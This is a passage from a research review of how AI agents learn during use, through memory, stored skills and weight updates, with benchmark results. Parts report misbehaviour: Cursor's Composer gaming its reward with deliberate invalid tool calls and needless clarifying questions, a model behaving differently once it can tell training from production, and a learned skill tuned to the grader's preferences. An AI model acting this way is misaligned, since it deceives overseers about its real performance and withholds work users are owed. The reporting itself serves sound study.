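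ChatGPT's original memory, from 2024, mostly saved facts when the user asked it to, and the entries went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, which can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to past tense after the trip. Users see only a summary, and *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits some of what ChatGPT remembers is not visible. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (2026) found in June that the ChatGPT and Codex memories did not fully merge, so developers can't count on information they give one product being available in the other. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok also remember past conversations, although Gemini does so only on personal accounts with an activity setting switched on.

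OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against using memory for rules that an agent must always follow. OpenAI recommends putting required team guidance in AGENTS.md, a shared instruction file. Anthropic points out that the model may not follow even written instructions, so it recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point without relying on the model to trigger it.

### Remembering and doing better

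A common way to test memory is to ask questions about the past. LoCoMo, the benchmark that Chhikara and colleagues used, has ten long conversations between pairs of people about their daily lives. Each conversation spans many sessions and comes with about 200 questions. Some questions require a single fact, and others require the system to combine facts from several sessions or work out when something happened. A second language model judges the answers.

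Mem0 scored 66.9 per cent on this test and its graph version 68.4 per cent. A model given the entire conversation scored highest, at 72.9 per cent. Chhikara and colleagues, who work at the company that makes Mem0, reasonably stress that it saves time and tokens. But the comparison also suggests that extraction loses information, and that LoCoMo's conversations are short enough for a model to handle without a memory store. Claude Code's context window can hold 200,000 tokens, or a million with some models.

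A high score on a recall test would not show that an agent works better because of what it remembers. A recall question, such as "In what unit does the orders table store prices?", identifies the fact the agent needs. A task such as "Prepare the revenue table for the board" does not mention units, so the agent has to realise that its note about them applies.

Asawa describes an agent that made a mistake while working on a series of medical cohort studies, even though its notepad contained the right information. It wrongly dismissed the notes as applying to a different study's data format. Another agent, which was forecasting sales, took its first feedback to mean that its forecast was too high, so it lowered the number. It took the next feedback to mean that the new forecast was too low, and went back to the original number. Combining the two lessons would have led it to a forecast in between.

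OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory come closer to measuring whether it uses what it remembers. They check, for example, whether meal suggestions for a user who once mentioned being vegetarian contain no meat. This still tests whether ChatGPT applies a stated fact, so it would not detect whether ChatGPT had become any better at planning meals.

Recall tests also lack a comparison with the same agent without its notes. An assistant with no notes might see a T-shirt priced at 1999 in the orders table and guess that the column is in cents. The assistant with notes would then score perfectly on recall but be no more accurate, though it might save a query. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who says that memory sped up document verification by 30 per cent. This claim is about performance rather than recall, but a testimonial cannot separate the effect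 of memory from other changes to the customer's system.

### Whether context is enough

Researchers disagree about how much an agent can learn from text in its context, without changes to its weights. Zhang and colleagues see context as a cheaper and more flexible alternative to further training. Stored text is easier to check and correct than weights, it can be moved to a different model, and a new entry takes effect on the next task. Zhang and colleagues also expect long contexts to keep getting cheaper. In their test with GPT-5.1, caching covered 91.8 per cent of the input tokens and cut input costs by 82.6 per cent.

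*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) adds that this kind of learning is immune to catastrophic forgetting, because the weights don't change. This is true of the abilities the model had at release, but the agent can still lose what it has learned since, as the collapse to 122 tokens shows. The advantage of notes is that anyone who kept a copy can restore them.

The case for changing the weights begins with the limits of the context window. Chhikara and colleagues argue that larger windows only postpone the problem, because months of work will outgrow any window and the important facts will be scattered among irrelevant ones. A memory store avoids the size limit, but the agent then depends on retrieving the right entries, and Xu and colleagues' argument about combinations of concepts suggests that it may need a great many entries.

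Some expertise is also hard to write down. An experienced maintainer may suspect the right file before being able to explain why. Zhang and colleagues concede that if the model cannot extract a useful lesson from a record of its work, the playbook will not contain one. Training the model on the same record does not require putting the lesson into words.

Asawa favours methods that change the weights, and suggests that developers train a model from the start to be good at learning and keep updating its weights in use, rather than look for ways to make a finished model adapt. This proposal has no results yet. In the early results Asawa does report, the simplest use of context, leaving past experience in the window, earned the highest total reward, ahead of more expensive memory systems. But the task sequences were only of medium length, and the first round included no systems that update their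 weights, so we can't tell from it which approach would do better over a longer run.

A note is enough for a fact like the one about cents. The hard parts are noticing the error, applying the lesson to the right column and dropping it after the migration, and changing the model's weights would not remove any of these difficulties. A model trained on "amount is in cents" would be just as wrong in May, and the developer could not fix it by deleting a line. The case for weight changes is stronger for skills that build up over thousands of small experiences, where the lesson is too diffuse to write down or too large to retrieve in pieces.

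## Learning reusable skills

A skill is a stored procedure that an agent loads when a task requires it. For example, to produce the monthly sales report, the company's assistant has to find the right table, leave out cancelled orders, convert the units, compare the total with last month's and use the layout that the finance team expects. A note that the orders table stores prices in cents helps with only one of these steps. If the assistant works out the whole procedure in February and stores it as a skill, it should not have to work it out again in March.

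### What a skill contains

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played Minecraft by writing small programs. It saved each program that worked, such as one for crafting a stone shovel, in a library for later use. To complete each of four new tasks in a fresh world, the agent needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 26 to 36 without it.

Today a skill is usually a folder. Its one required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a one-line description, and the rest is instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At first the agent sees only the names and descriptions of its skills, and it reads the full instructions when a description fits the task. A library of fifty skills therefore takes up little of the context window until the agent needs one.

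*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a survey by Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a rule for when the job is finished, and an interface through which other skills can use it. For the sales report, the condition is a request for monthly revenue, and the procedure is the list of steps, perhaps with a script that runs the query. The job is finished when the total matches the payment provider's figure. The interface might be a fixed output format, so that a skill for board presentations can use the table.

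In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of these folders that people had published, though some appear in more than one source. In the sample they could download, 60 per cent contained a single file, and the typical SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long. The average score on their quality scale was 6.2 out of 12. Downloaded skills can also contain malicious instructions.

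### How an agent builds a library

An agent that learns its own skills goes through a cycle, and *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of it. The agent reads the task, looks through its skill library, does the task, and receives a score with comments. It may then write a new skill or revise an old one, and it keeps the changed library for the next task. The instructions tell the agent to write down a general method and leave out details specific to the task it has just done, such as file paths.

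In this way, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a skill for answering questions about company accounts. The skill's steps include checking whether the question is about a single line or a combined total, whether the table is in thousands or millions, and what order the years should go in. The skill also lists common mistakes, such as giving cash alone when the answer should also include short-term investments.

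Testing a skill means running it, preferably on a case other than the one that produced it. In the sales example, the assistant could run its February procedure on December's orders and compare the result with the published figure. Choosing the right skill gets harder as the library grows. Ding and colleagues separate retrieval, which narrows a large library to a few candidates, from routing, which picks the skill to use at a given step. A person or an automated process also has to merge duplicates and remove outdated skills.

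Methods for revising skills differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some rewrite a skill after one failed run, and others look for patterns across many runs. Ding and colleagues' system, D2Skill, runs each task with and without the retrieved skills and uses the difference in success as the training reward. This difference is more informative than success alone, because an agent can succeed while ignoring its skills.

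### Human-written and self-written skills

Li and colleagues tested 18 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without human-written skills. Nearly all the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Each agent attempted each task three times under each condition, and a program checked the results. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to find the right one among those supplied.

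Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 per cent to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Pass rates rose by 28.8 points on natural science tasks but by only 11.6 on software engineering tasks, probably because models already learn many software procedures in training. Short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, and exhaustive ones by 0.7.

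These figures are close to a best case because Li and colleagues took skills from the top quarter of their quality scale and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. An average skill will probably help less on an average task.

Three of the agents also wrote their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. All three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Some of the skills contained mistakes stated confidently. But in other runs the second session never found the skills, or the writing stage interfered with the solving stage, so the drop does not measure only the quality of the skills.

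### Four ways to write a skill

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that agents can use to write skills. It has 20 tasks with 100 variants in total, such as the same court form with different details to fill in. A model writes skills from one variant of a task, and an agent then uses them on all of that task's variants. Six models wrote skills, but the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used them all, so differences in the results come mainly from the skills.

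| Method | How the skill comes about | Key points covered | Skills actually used | Variants solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | | | | 10.2% |
| One-shot | The agent writes it in one pass | 37.3% | 71.0% | 30.4% |
| Self-feedback | The agent tries it, reviews its own attempt and revises | 36.6% | 66.9% | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | After a failure, the agent questions a teacher who has the human-written skill but does not reveal it | 40.1% | 60.2% | 27.5% |
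| Structured creator | The agent follows fixed stages of analysis, writing and checking | 41.1% | 84.5% | 27.3% |
| Human-written | A person writes it | 92.8% | 87.7% | 74.5% |

All four methods roughly tripled the score but stayed far below the score with human-written skills. The differences among the four are too small to rank them. When Zhong and colleagues repeated some of the runs, the scores had standard deviations of 13 to 17 points. The order of the methods also changed from one model to another.

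Self-written skills helped here but hurt in Li and colleagues' test, from which 17 of the 20 tasks come, probably in large part because of how the tasks were chosen. Zhong and colleagues kept only variants that their agent failed at least half the time without a skill, so a bad skill could not lower the pass rate much. The three agents in Li and colleagues' test passed 36 to 47 per cent of tasks unaided. The selection also makes the human-written skills look better than they are, because each variant had to be solved at least once with them.

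Larger models did not reliably write better skills. For a task about earthquakes near the edge of the Pacific plate, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that hard-coded the plate name, column name and map projection, so the skill failed on variants with a different plate or projection. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 wrote a skill that looked for the right column among several possible names, which made it easier to reuse.

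### Outside feedback and self-review

Zhong and colleagues then extended two of the methods to four rounds, using Sonnet 4.6 on three office tasks. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. The skills covered no more of the key points than before, and the agent's actions moved further from those of a successful run. With teacher feedback, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round.

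The likely cause is that self-review adds little information. Suppose the assistant's sales skill leaves out the division by 100. The query runs and the report looks normal. Each time the assistant reviews the attempt, it has the same mistaken belief about the column that it had when it wrote the skill, so it may polish the layout and leave the error. If a finance manager replies that the total is a hundred times too large, the assistant gets information it could not have worked out from its own record. Agentic Context Engineering had the same problem with its playbook when it labelled financial figures without the correct answers.

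The first self-review can still help because running a skill produces some outside information, such as an error message or a missing file. Once the agent has fixed those faults, later reviews mostly rearrange the skill's text.

The four-round result comes from only three tasks and one model, so it is evidence about the effect of repetition and does not show that a teacher is always better. In the main comparison, which used fewer rounds and all six models, self-feedback scored 53.5 per cent on these same office tasks, against 30.9 for teacher feedback. A teacher's advice can make the skills longer, and the agent used a smaller share of the skills produced with teacher feedback than of those produced by any other method.

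### Agents that build their own checks

Often an agent has neither a teacher nor a program that can check whether it succeeded. In *OpenSkill*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to use public documents in place of both. Their system starts with only a task and its input files. It searches the web for documentation, code and tutorials, and plans one to four skills. A separate search collects facts that a program can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the output format of a library function.

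The agent then writes the skills and uses them on the task. A second session of the model writes tests from the collected facts, without access to the first session's reasoning or code. If a test fails, the agent revises the skills, and the system can search again if the failure seems to come from missing knowledge. The system stops when every test passes or after three rounds of revision. The benchmark's real tests score the result only after the system stops.

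On an earlier version of Li and colleagues' benchmark, this method raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5 to 43.6 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 25.0 to 42.1 per cent. With human-written skills, the two models scored 44.5 and 44.8 per cent respectively. With the best competing automatic method, they scored 34.7 and 33.3 per cent. The gains were much smaller on two other benchmarks. On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, Opus went from 81.6 to 82.7 per cent.

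The system's own tests were weak predictors of the real test results. They matched the real result on 60.7 per cent of 84 tasks, while a checker that rejected everything would have matched on 51.2 per cent. Of the tasks that passed the system's tests, 43 per cent failed the real ones, although about half of those were near misses. In a sample of 15 tasks, the system's tests addressed 89 per cent of the purposes behind the real tests, but a test can address the right purpose and still check for the wrong number.

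This seems consistent with the finding about self-review. Although the agent wrote its own tests and its skills came close to the human-written ones, the facts in those tests and much of the content of the skills came from outside the model. Whether self-review helps probably depends on where the information comes from, and a model can review its own work usefully if it has something new to compare the work with.

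OpenSkill's results with more rounds fit this explanation. On SocialMaze, accuracy was 82.7 per cent with a limit of three rounds, 79.9 with five and 78.0 with ten. The last two scores are below the 81.6 per cent that the agent scored with no skill. Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the skills come to suit the system's tests better than the task. Later rounds bring few new facts, and in each one the agent may change a correct procedure to satisfy a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar decline with self-feedback.

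The two studies are therefore compatible, though neither proves the explanation. Nobody has yet compared plain self-review, document-based tests and a teacher over the same number of rounds on the same tasks. OpenSkill is also not quite fully separated from the real tests. According to an appendix, the session that writes OpenSkill's own tests can receive one pass-or-fail signal from the real tests when the system asks it for deeper ones. This signal carries very little information, but it is the most useful kind of outside feedback.

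Anthropic's skill-creator, a ready-made skill for writing other skills, raised Opus 4.6's score by 9.2 points in Yan and colleagues' test but lowered Opus 4.7's by 8.1 points in Li and colleagues' test. The tasks, models and procedures all differed, so an evaluator can't quote either number as the tool's general effect.

### Skills and plain experience

OpenSkill tests each skill on the task it was built for, which is closer to preparation than to learning on the job. Guan and colleagues tested whether earlier tasks help with later, different ones. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work) from easier to harder, so that later tasks could draw on earlier ones. In finance, an agent begins by finding figures in a table and later calculates a company's cost of capital.

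Three models did the tasks in order, keeping their context and skills from one task to the next, and also did each task independently with everything reset. Working in order raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16 per cent of the independent score.

Skills may not have caused that improvement, because the agents also kept their earlier work and the comments on it. Guan and colleagues therefore added a condition in which two of the models kept the work and comments but could not write skills. Across three fields, the average was 0.469 for independent attempts, 0.585 with the work and comments alone, and 0.582 when the models also maintained skills, so the skills added nothing on average.

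But the agents with skills also had the context, so the comparison measures what skills add while the experience is still in the context window. The study did not test skills alone. An assistant that starts a new session every morning no longer has last month's conversations, so its alternative to a skill is a short note or nothing. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to score well with the graders. The GPT-5.3-Codex skill for company accounts includes advice to write numbers in the style that the judge's scoring favors, which would be of little use in real accounting work.

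The results differed by type of task, which the averages don't show. Agents did better with skills in five of six comparisons on questions with one exact answer, and tied in the sixth. They did better with plain context in five of six comparisons on open-ended questions, where a model graded the answers against a list of criteria. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.596 on open-ended healthcare questions with plain context and 0.521 with skills. A fixed procedure helps an agent put years in the right order, but it can also lead the agent to structure a medical answer like the previous one.

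### Where learned skills hurt

Zhong and colleagues found the same division. Learned skills helped most on jobs with a stable sequence of steps. The agent filled in none of the court forms correctly without skills, and between 33 and 69 per cent with learned skills, depending on the method. On travel planning, where each request has its own constraints, its success rate fell from 40 per cent without a skill to between 3 and 17 per cent with one. On sorting messy files, it fell from 33 per cent to between 8 and 14 per cent.

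Human-written skills can do harm too. They lowered the pass rate on 13 of Li and colleagues' 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a needlessly complicated procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have chosen itself, or sent the agent to a program it could not debug. They recommend that a skill include its limits and a simpler alternative. For example, the sales skill could include a note that it covers completed orders in the main database and that a quick estimate needs only the query.

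A larger skill library is not necessarily better. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote 384 skills across Guan and colleagues' five fields, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. GPT-4o used its skills less often, and a grading model gave them an average of 5.7 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for GPT-5.3-Codex's skills. Having many small skills for single tasks makes it harder to find the one that applies.

### What a skill test has to score

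A pass rate does not show why a skill failed. The instructions may have been wrong, the agent may not have opened them, or it may have followed them and made a mistake elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues therefore score the written skill, the agent's actions and the final result separately. For example, the agent used 84.5 per cent of the structured creator's skills, a higher share than for any other automatic method, but solved slightly fewer variants than it did with the other methods. The problem was the content of the skills, so getting the agent to open them more often would not have helped much.

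Scores for a skill's text can also mislead. On a task of counting objects in a video, the skills learned from teacher feedback covered the fewest key points but solved the most variants, 53 per cent compared with 40 per cent for the human-written skills. The teacher-feedback skills specified exactly how closely an image had to match, which the other learned skills left open. A judge comparing a skill with a human-written model answer gives no credit for a detail that the answer lacks.

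The final result should include the tokens and time used. Ding and colleagues found that most skill benchmarks record only pass or fail. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the agent used an average of 727,000 tokens per attempt without a skill and 390,000 with skills from self-feedback. Writing the skill also takes tokens and time. OpenSkill used about 749,000 tokens and took 39 minutes per task, which is reasonable for a report that the assistant prepares every month but not for a job it does once.

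Evaluating whether a skill transfers takes several tests. Testing it on new variants of the same task shows whether it depends on details of the original. Zhong and colleagues found that learned skills did about as well on new variants as on the variant they were learned from, so the skills' main weakness was missing content rather than overfitting to one example. Transfer to different tasks in the same field is harder, and Guan and colleagues found no average benefit there beyond context.

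A skill may also have to work with another model, since a company that replaces the model in its assistant will want to keep its skill library. Yan and colleagues gave four weaker models skills written by Opus 4.6, and the models improved without any changes to the skill files. The weaker models did worse with skills from AutoSkill, a competing method, than with no skills. Results also depend on the harness. With the same human-written skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8 per cent of Li and colleagues' tasks in Google's own harness and 52.8 per cent in another.

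In most of these tests, the agent starts without memory and chooses from a small set of suitable skills. But a company's assistant has notes from earlier work and a mixed library of skills, some of them out of date. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is designed for that situation. It compares agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill, or a free choice from an installed library, each with memory on and off, and runs every model in four harnesses. Its first version describes the design and tasks but reports no results.

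## Learning by changing the model's weights

A note or a skill helps only when its text is in the context window. If the vendor trains the model on records of the agent's work, the lesson is stored in the weights and the agent doesn't have to retrieve it. The vendor collects these records, infers which actions were good or bad, adjusts the weights to make the good ones more likely, checks the new version and releases it. The new version produces the next batch of records.

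The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Before release, developers can run a coding model in simulated environments where a test suite supplies the reward, but after release the reward has to come from what happens in real use.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its coding model Composer in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that begins with billions of tokens from people using the current version. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, which a training system uses to update the weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant regressions. The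 cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

The short interval keeps the training data on-policy, meaning they come from the same version of the model that the training updates, or nearly so. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

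Cursor could avoid some of this trouble by training only in simulation, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production.

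Cursor tested the newly trained version on some live users of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These are modest gains in how users reacted. The post does not give the scores from the regression tests, so it is weak evidence about how well Composer kept its other abilities.

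### How Composer gamed its reward

Training on live use also taught Composer to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor threw away any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a real attempt at a hard task earns +1 three times in ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.4. A broken call earns nothing, because the example never enters training. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, which makes broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

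In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because users who want their work done will object. This is convincing for broken tool calls, but a clarifying question can look reasonable every time, so an agent that asks too many is noticeable only from its overall rate. An agent that edits only when success is likely could even increase the share of its edits that users keep. Tests therefore need to measure how often the agent attempts the work as well as how well it does it.

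### Why the signal is hard to obtain

Most users do not grade an agent's work. A developer who receives the monthly sales report might ask for a chart, change the subject or close the window. If the developer says nothing about the report, it may have been right, or the developer may have given up and written the query by hand. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained models on WildFeedback, a set of real conversations filtered for signs of feedback. The filter kept only about 3 per cent of the original collection.

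A vendor can train a model on a measure that stands in for users' approval, such as how long people keep talking, but the model then learns whatever increases that measure. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that training a chatbot towards longer conversations tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Rewarding signs of joy as well as length cut the share of controversial messages from 17 to 8.5 per cent.

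Even an explicit complaint may be of limited use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model learns more from the content of users' complaints than from knowing only that they were unhappy. The content helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

Real situations also happen only once, but GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If the company's assistant moves a live database to a new format, it can't go back and try three other ways. Without other attempts to compare, a success might mean that its approach was good or that the job was easy.

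### Training on a user's correction

Self-distillation doesn't need the missing comparison because it uses the model as its own teacher. In the sales example, the model could fix its query once the developer told it that the column stores cents. Self-distillation trains the model to answer as it would have after seeing that reply, even when the reply isn't there.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do this token by token. For the i-th token of the original answer, the training signal is

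Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / p(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here x is the conversation before the answer, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token, and o is the user's next message. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only yes or no, the model adds a needless explanation, and the user complains. Once the complaint is in the context, the extra words become less likely. If the probability of one of those words falls from 60 to 6 per cent, A is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in future. If the user's next message is an unrelated sum, the probabilities and the weights hardly change.

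The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 conversations and tested them before and after. In the table, "filtered" means the WildFeedback conversations and "unfiltered" means a random sample of the same size. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
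| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| After filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| After unfiltered conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| After filtered conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| After copying the recorded answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

The smaller model gained most in chat quality but got worse at maths and coding. Training models to copy the recorded answers did far more damage, probably because many of those answers came from older, weaker models and had left users dissatisfied. Some of the other differences are small enough to be noise. The conversations were old logs from other companies' models, so the test covers one round of training and not a continuing cycle.

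In a separate experiment with a simulated user, the model adapted to the user's preferred writing style within about 50 interactions. When the user switched to preferring the opposite style after 250 interactions, the model adapted again.

### A simulated homework class

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) combines this kind of correction with ordinary rewards in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. After each action, a separate judge model reads what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint for self-distillation. Judging and training run in the background, so users do not wait for them.

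In the main test, language models played three users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly feedback with phrases such as "well done!". The opening request never mentioned these preferences. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet the user's preferences three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users, and lower is better.

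| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes kept by Mem0, weights unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training on hints alone was slow because few replies contain one. With a separate model for each user, training on both signals was no faster than keeping notes. It was faster only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues think this is because the users' preferences were related. The three also asked for different kinds of work, so the model could learn all their preferences without conflict. Two students with opposite preferences would be a harder test. These results measure how quickly the agent adapted, not whether it became worse at anything else.

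### Learning more from a single attempt

An agent that gets only one attempt at each job can still train on that attempt more than once. CLaaS ("continual learning as a service") keeps recent attempts and their scores in a replay buffer and draws on them repeatedly for training. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original model unchanged. The system loads each new adapter while the agent keeps working.

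*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on an agent that had to follow complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The simulated user changed its tactics as the agent improved. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five groups and saved a version of the agent after each group.

Without learning, the agent followed the rules in 27.2 per cent of cases. With examples in its context window, it followed them in 24.1 per cent. Self-distillation raised the final score to 75.2 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for the next-best training method. That final score covers scenarios the agent had already trained on. Its average of 61.2 per cent on groups of scenarios it had not yet seen is better evidence that what it learned generalised.

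Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the agent's best score on each earlier group with its score on that group at the end. Scores fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points with self-distillation and 8.9 with examples in context. But every group came from the same task, so the measure would not show whether the agent had forgotten how to do other tasks, such as writing a database query.

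Replay works only while the stored attempts still resemble what the current model would do. With one of the other training methods, results improved as the system kept each attempt for longer, up to 25 weight updates, but became unstable at 50. The system also needs a score for every attempt. In this experiment, a program could check whether the agent had followed the rules, but that is not possible for most office work.

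### Protecting old abilities

Much of the research on weight updates is about catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation to learn from expert demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, and a copy of the model that can also see a demonstration acts as the teacher. Because the model trains on its own answers rather than someone else's wording, its behaviour should change less.

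One model was trained with self-distillation on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next. Scores on general tests also held up much better with self-distillation, although some forgetting remained. Self-distillation took about four times as long as direct imitation. With a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from a demonstration, it did worse than imitation.

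The same study taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model got 89 per cent of answers fully right after self-distillation, compared with 80 per cent after direct imitation. A model given the correct article with each question got 91 per cent, so for plain facts, supplying the right text worked just as well as training. Training on the model's own answers also does not guarantee that it keeps its old abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training increased forgetting.

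Sparse memory finetuning instead limits which weights can change. The model has a pool of a million memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. The aim is to update slots that matter for the new material and leave alone those that the model uses for everything. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* ranks each slot by

(its share of all reads in the new batch) × log [(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

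where B is the number of batches of general text used for comparison and b is the number of those in which the model read the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1 per cent of reads in the new batch, and B is 1,000. A slot that appears in 9 of the general batches scores 0.01 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.046. A slot that appears in 999 of them scores about 0.00001, so training leaves it alone.

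After a small model learned 1,000 trivia facts through sparse memory finetuning, its score on a separate test of older knowledge fell by 11 per cent. The score fell by 71 per cent when the model learned with an adapter, and by 89 per cent when training could change every weight. The original method needs a model that has memory slots from the start, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added slots to models that had already finished training, again with little forgetting.

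*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable test, which used the method to teach medical exam questions to a very small model. The model's score on the questions rose by 2.5 points, and its scores on older abilities stayed within about a point of their previous levels. A LoRA adapter and full finetuning produced larger gains but more forgetting. The method may therefore preserve old abilities partly by learning less, so a vendor has to measure both learning and forgetting.

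### Training data that the model writes itself

A single document is often too little to train on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a model on questions about short encyclopaedia passages without showing it the passages during the test. It got 32.7 per cent right before training and only 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself.

The SEAL system has the model write its own study material, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. SEAL trains a copy of the model on each version of the material and tests the copy. The model then learns to write more material like the versions that worked. Accuracy rose to 39.7 per cent with the model's first attempts at study material and to 47.0 per cent after it had practised writing it. Material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

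SEAL had no specific safeguard against forgetting, and the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones. Testing each piece of study material took 30 to 45 seconds and required questions with known answers, which a company's internal documents rarely include. The researchers also fixed when and how the model trained, so SEAL does not show an agent retraining its own model unasked. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, but that SEAL limits it to training data and a few settings.

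### Shared updates and separate copies

All Composer users receive the same updates. This gives the vendor far more data and lets everyone benefit from what the model learns from one group of users. It also gives evaluators a single system to test at any moment. But a new version every five hours would mean up to about 870 versions from January through June, and any test that takes longer than five hours may finish after Cursor has replaced the version being tested. A shared update can also spread one company's habits to another. If most customers store prices in cents, the model may learn to divide by 100 for a customer who does not.

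With separate weights, each customer has its own adapter on a shared base model. A mistake affects only that customer, and the vendor can undo it without removing anyone else's lessons. But 1,000 customers with weekly updates would produce 26,000 versions in half a year, and a good result for one customer's version is limited evidence that another customer's will work well. The vendor can run the same automatic checks on every version, but people could examine only a sample. Each adapter also has less data to learn from. Cursor needs large batches of data even when it learns from all its users. It has said only that it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

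Both designs are worse than notes when the vendor changes the underlying model. An adapter is trained to work with a specific set of weights, so the vendor has to train a new one from the old records, if it kept them. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studied agents with frozen weights, found that lessons stored outside the model remained useful after a switch to a different model.

Chan warns that many alignment methods and evaluations assume one unchanging base model (*In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference).

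### Live products by late 2026

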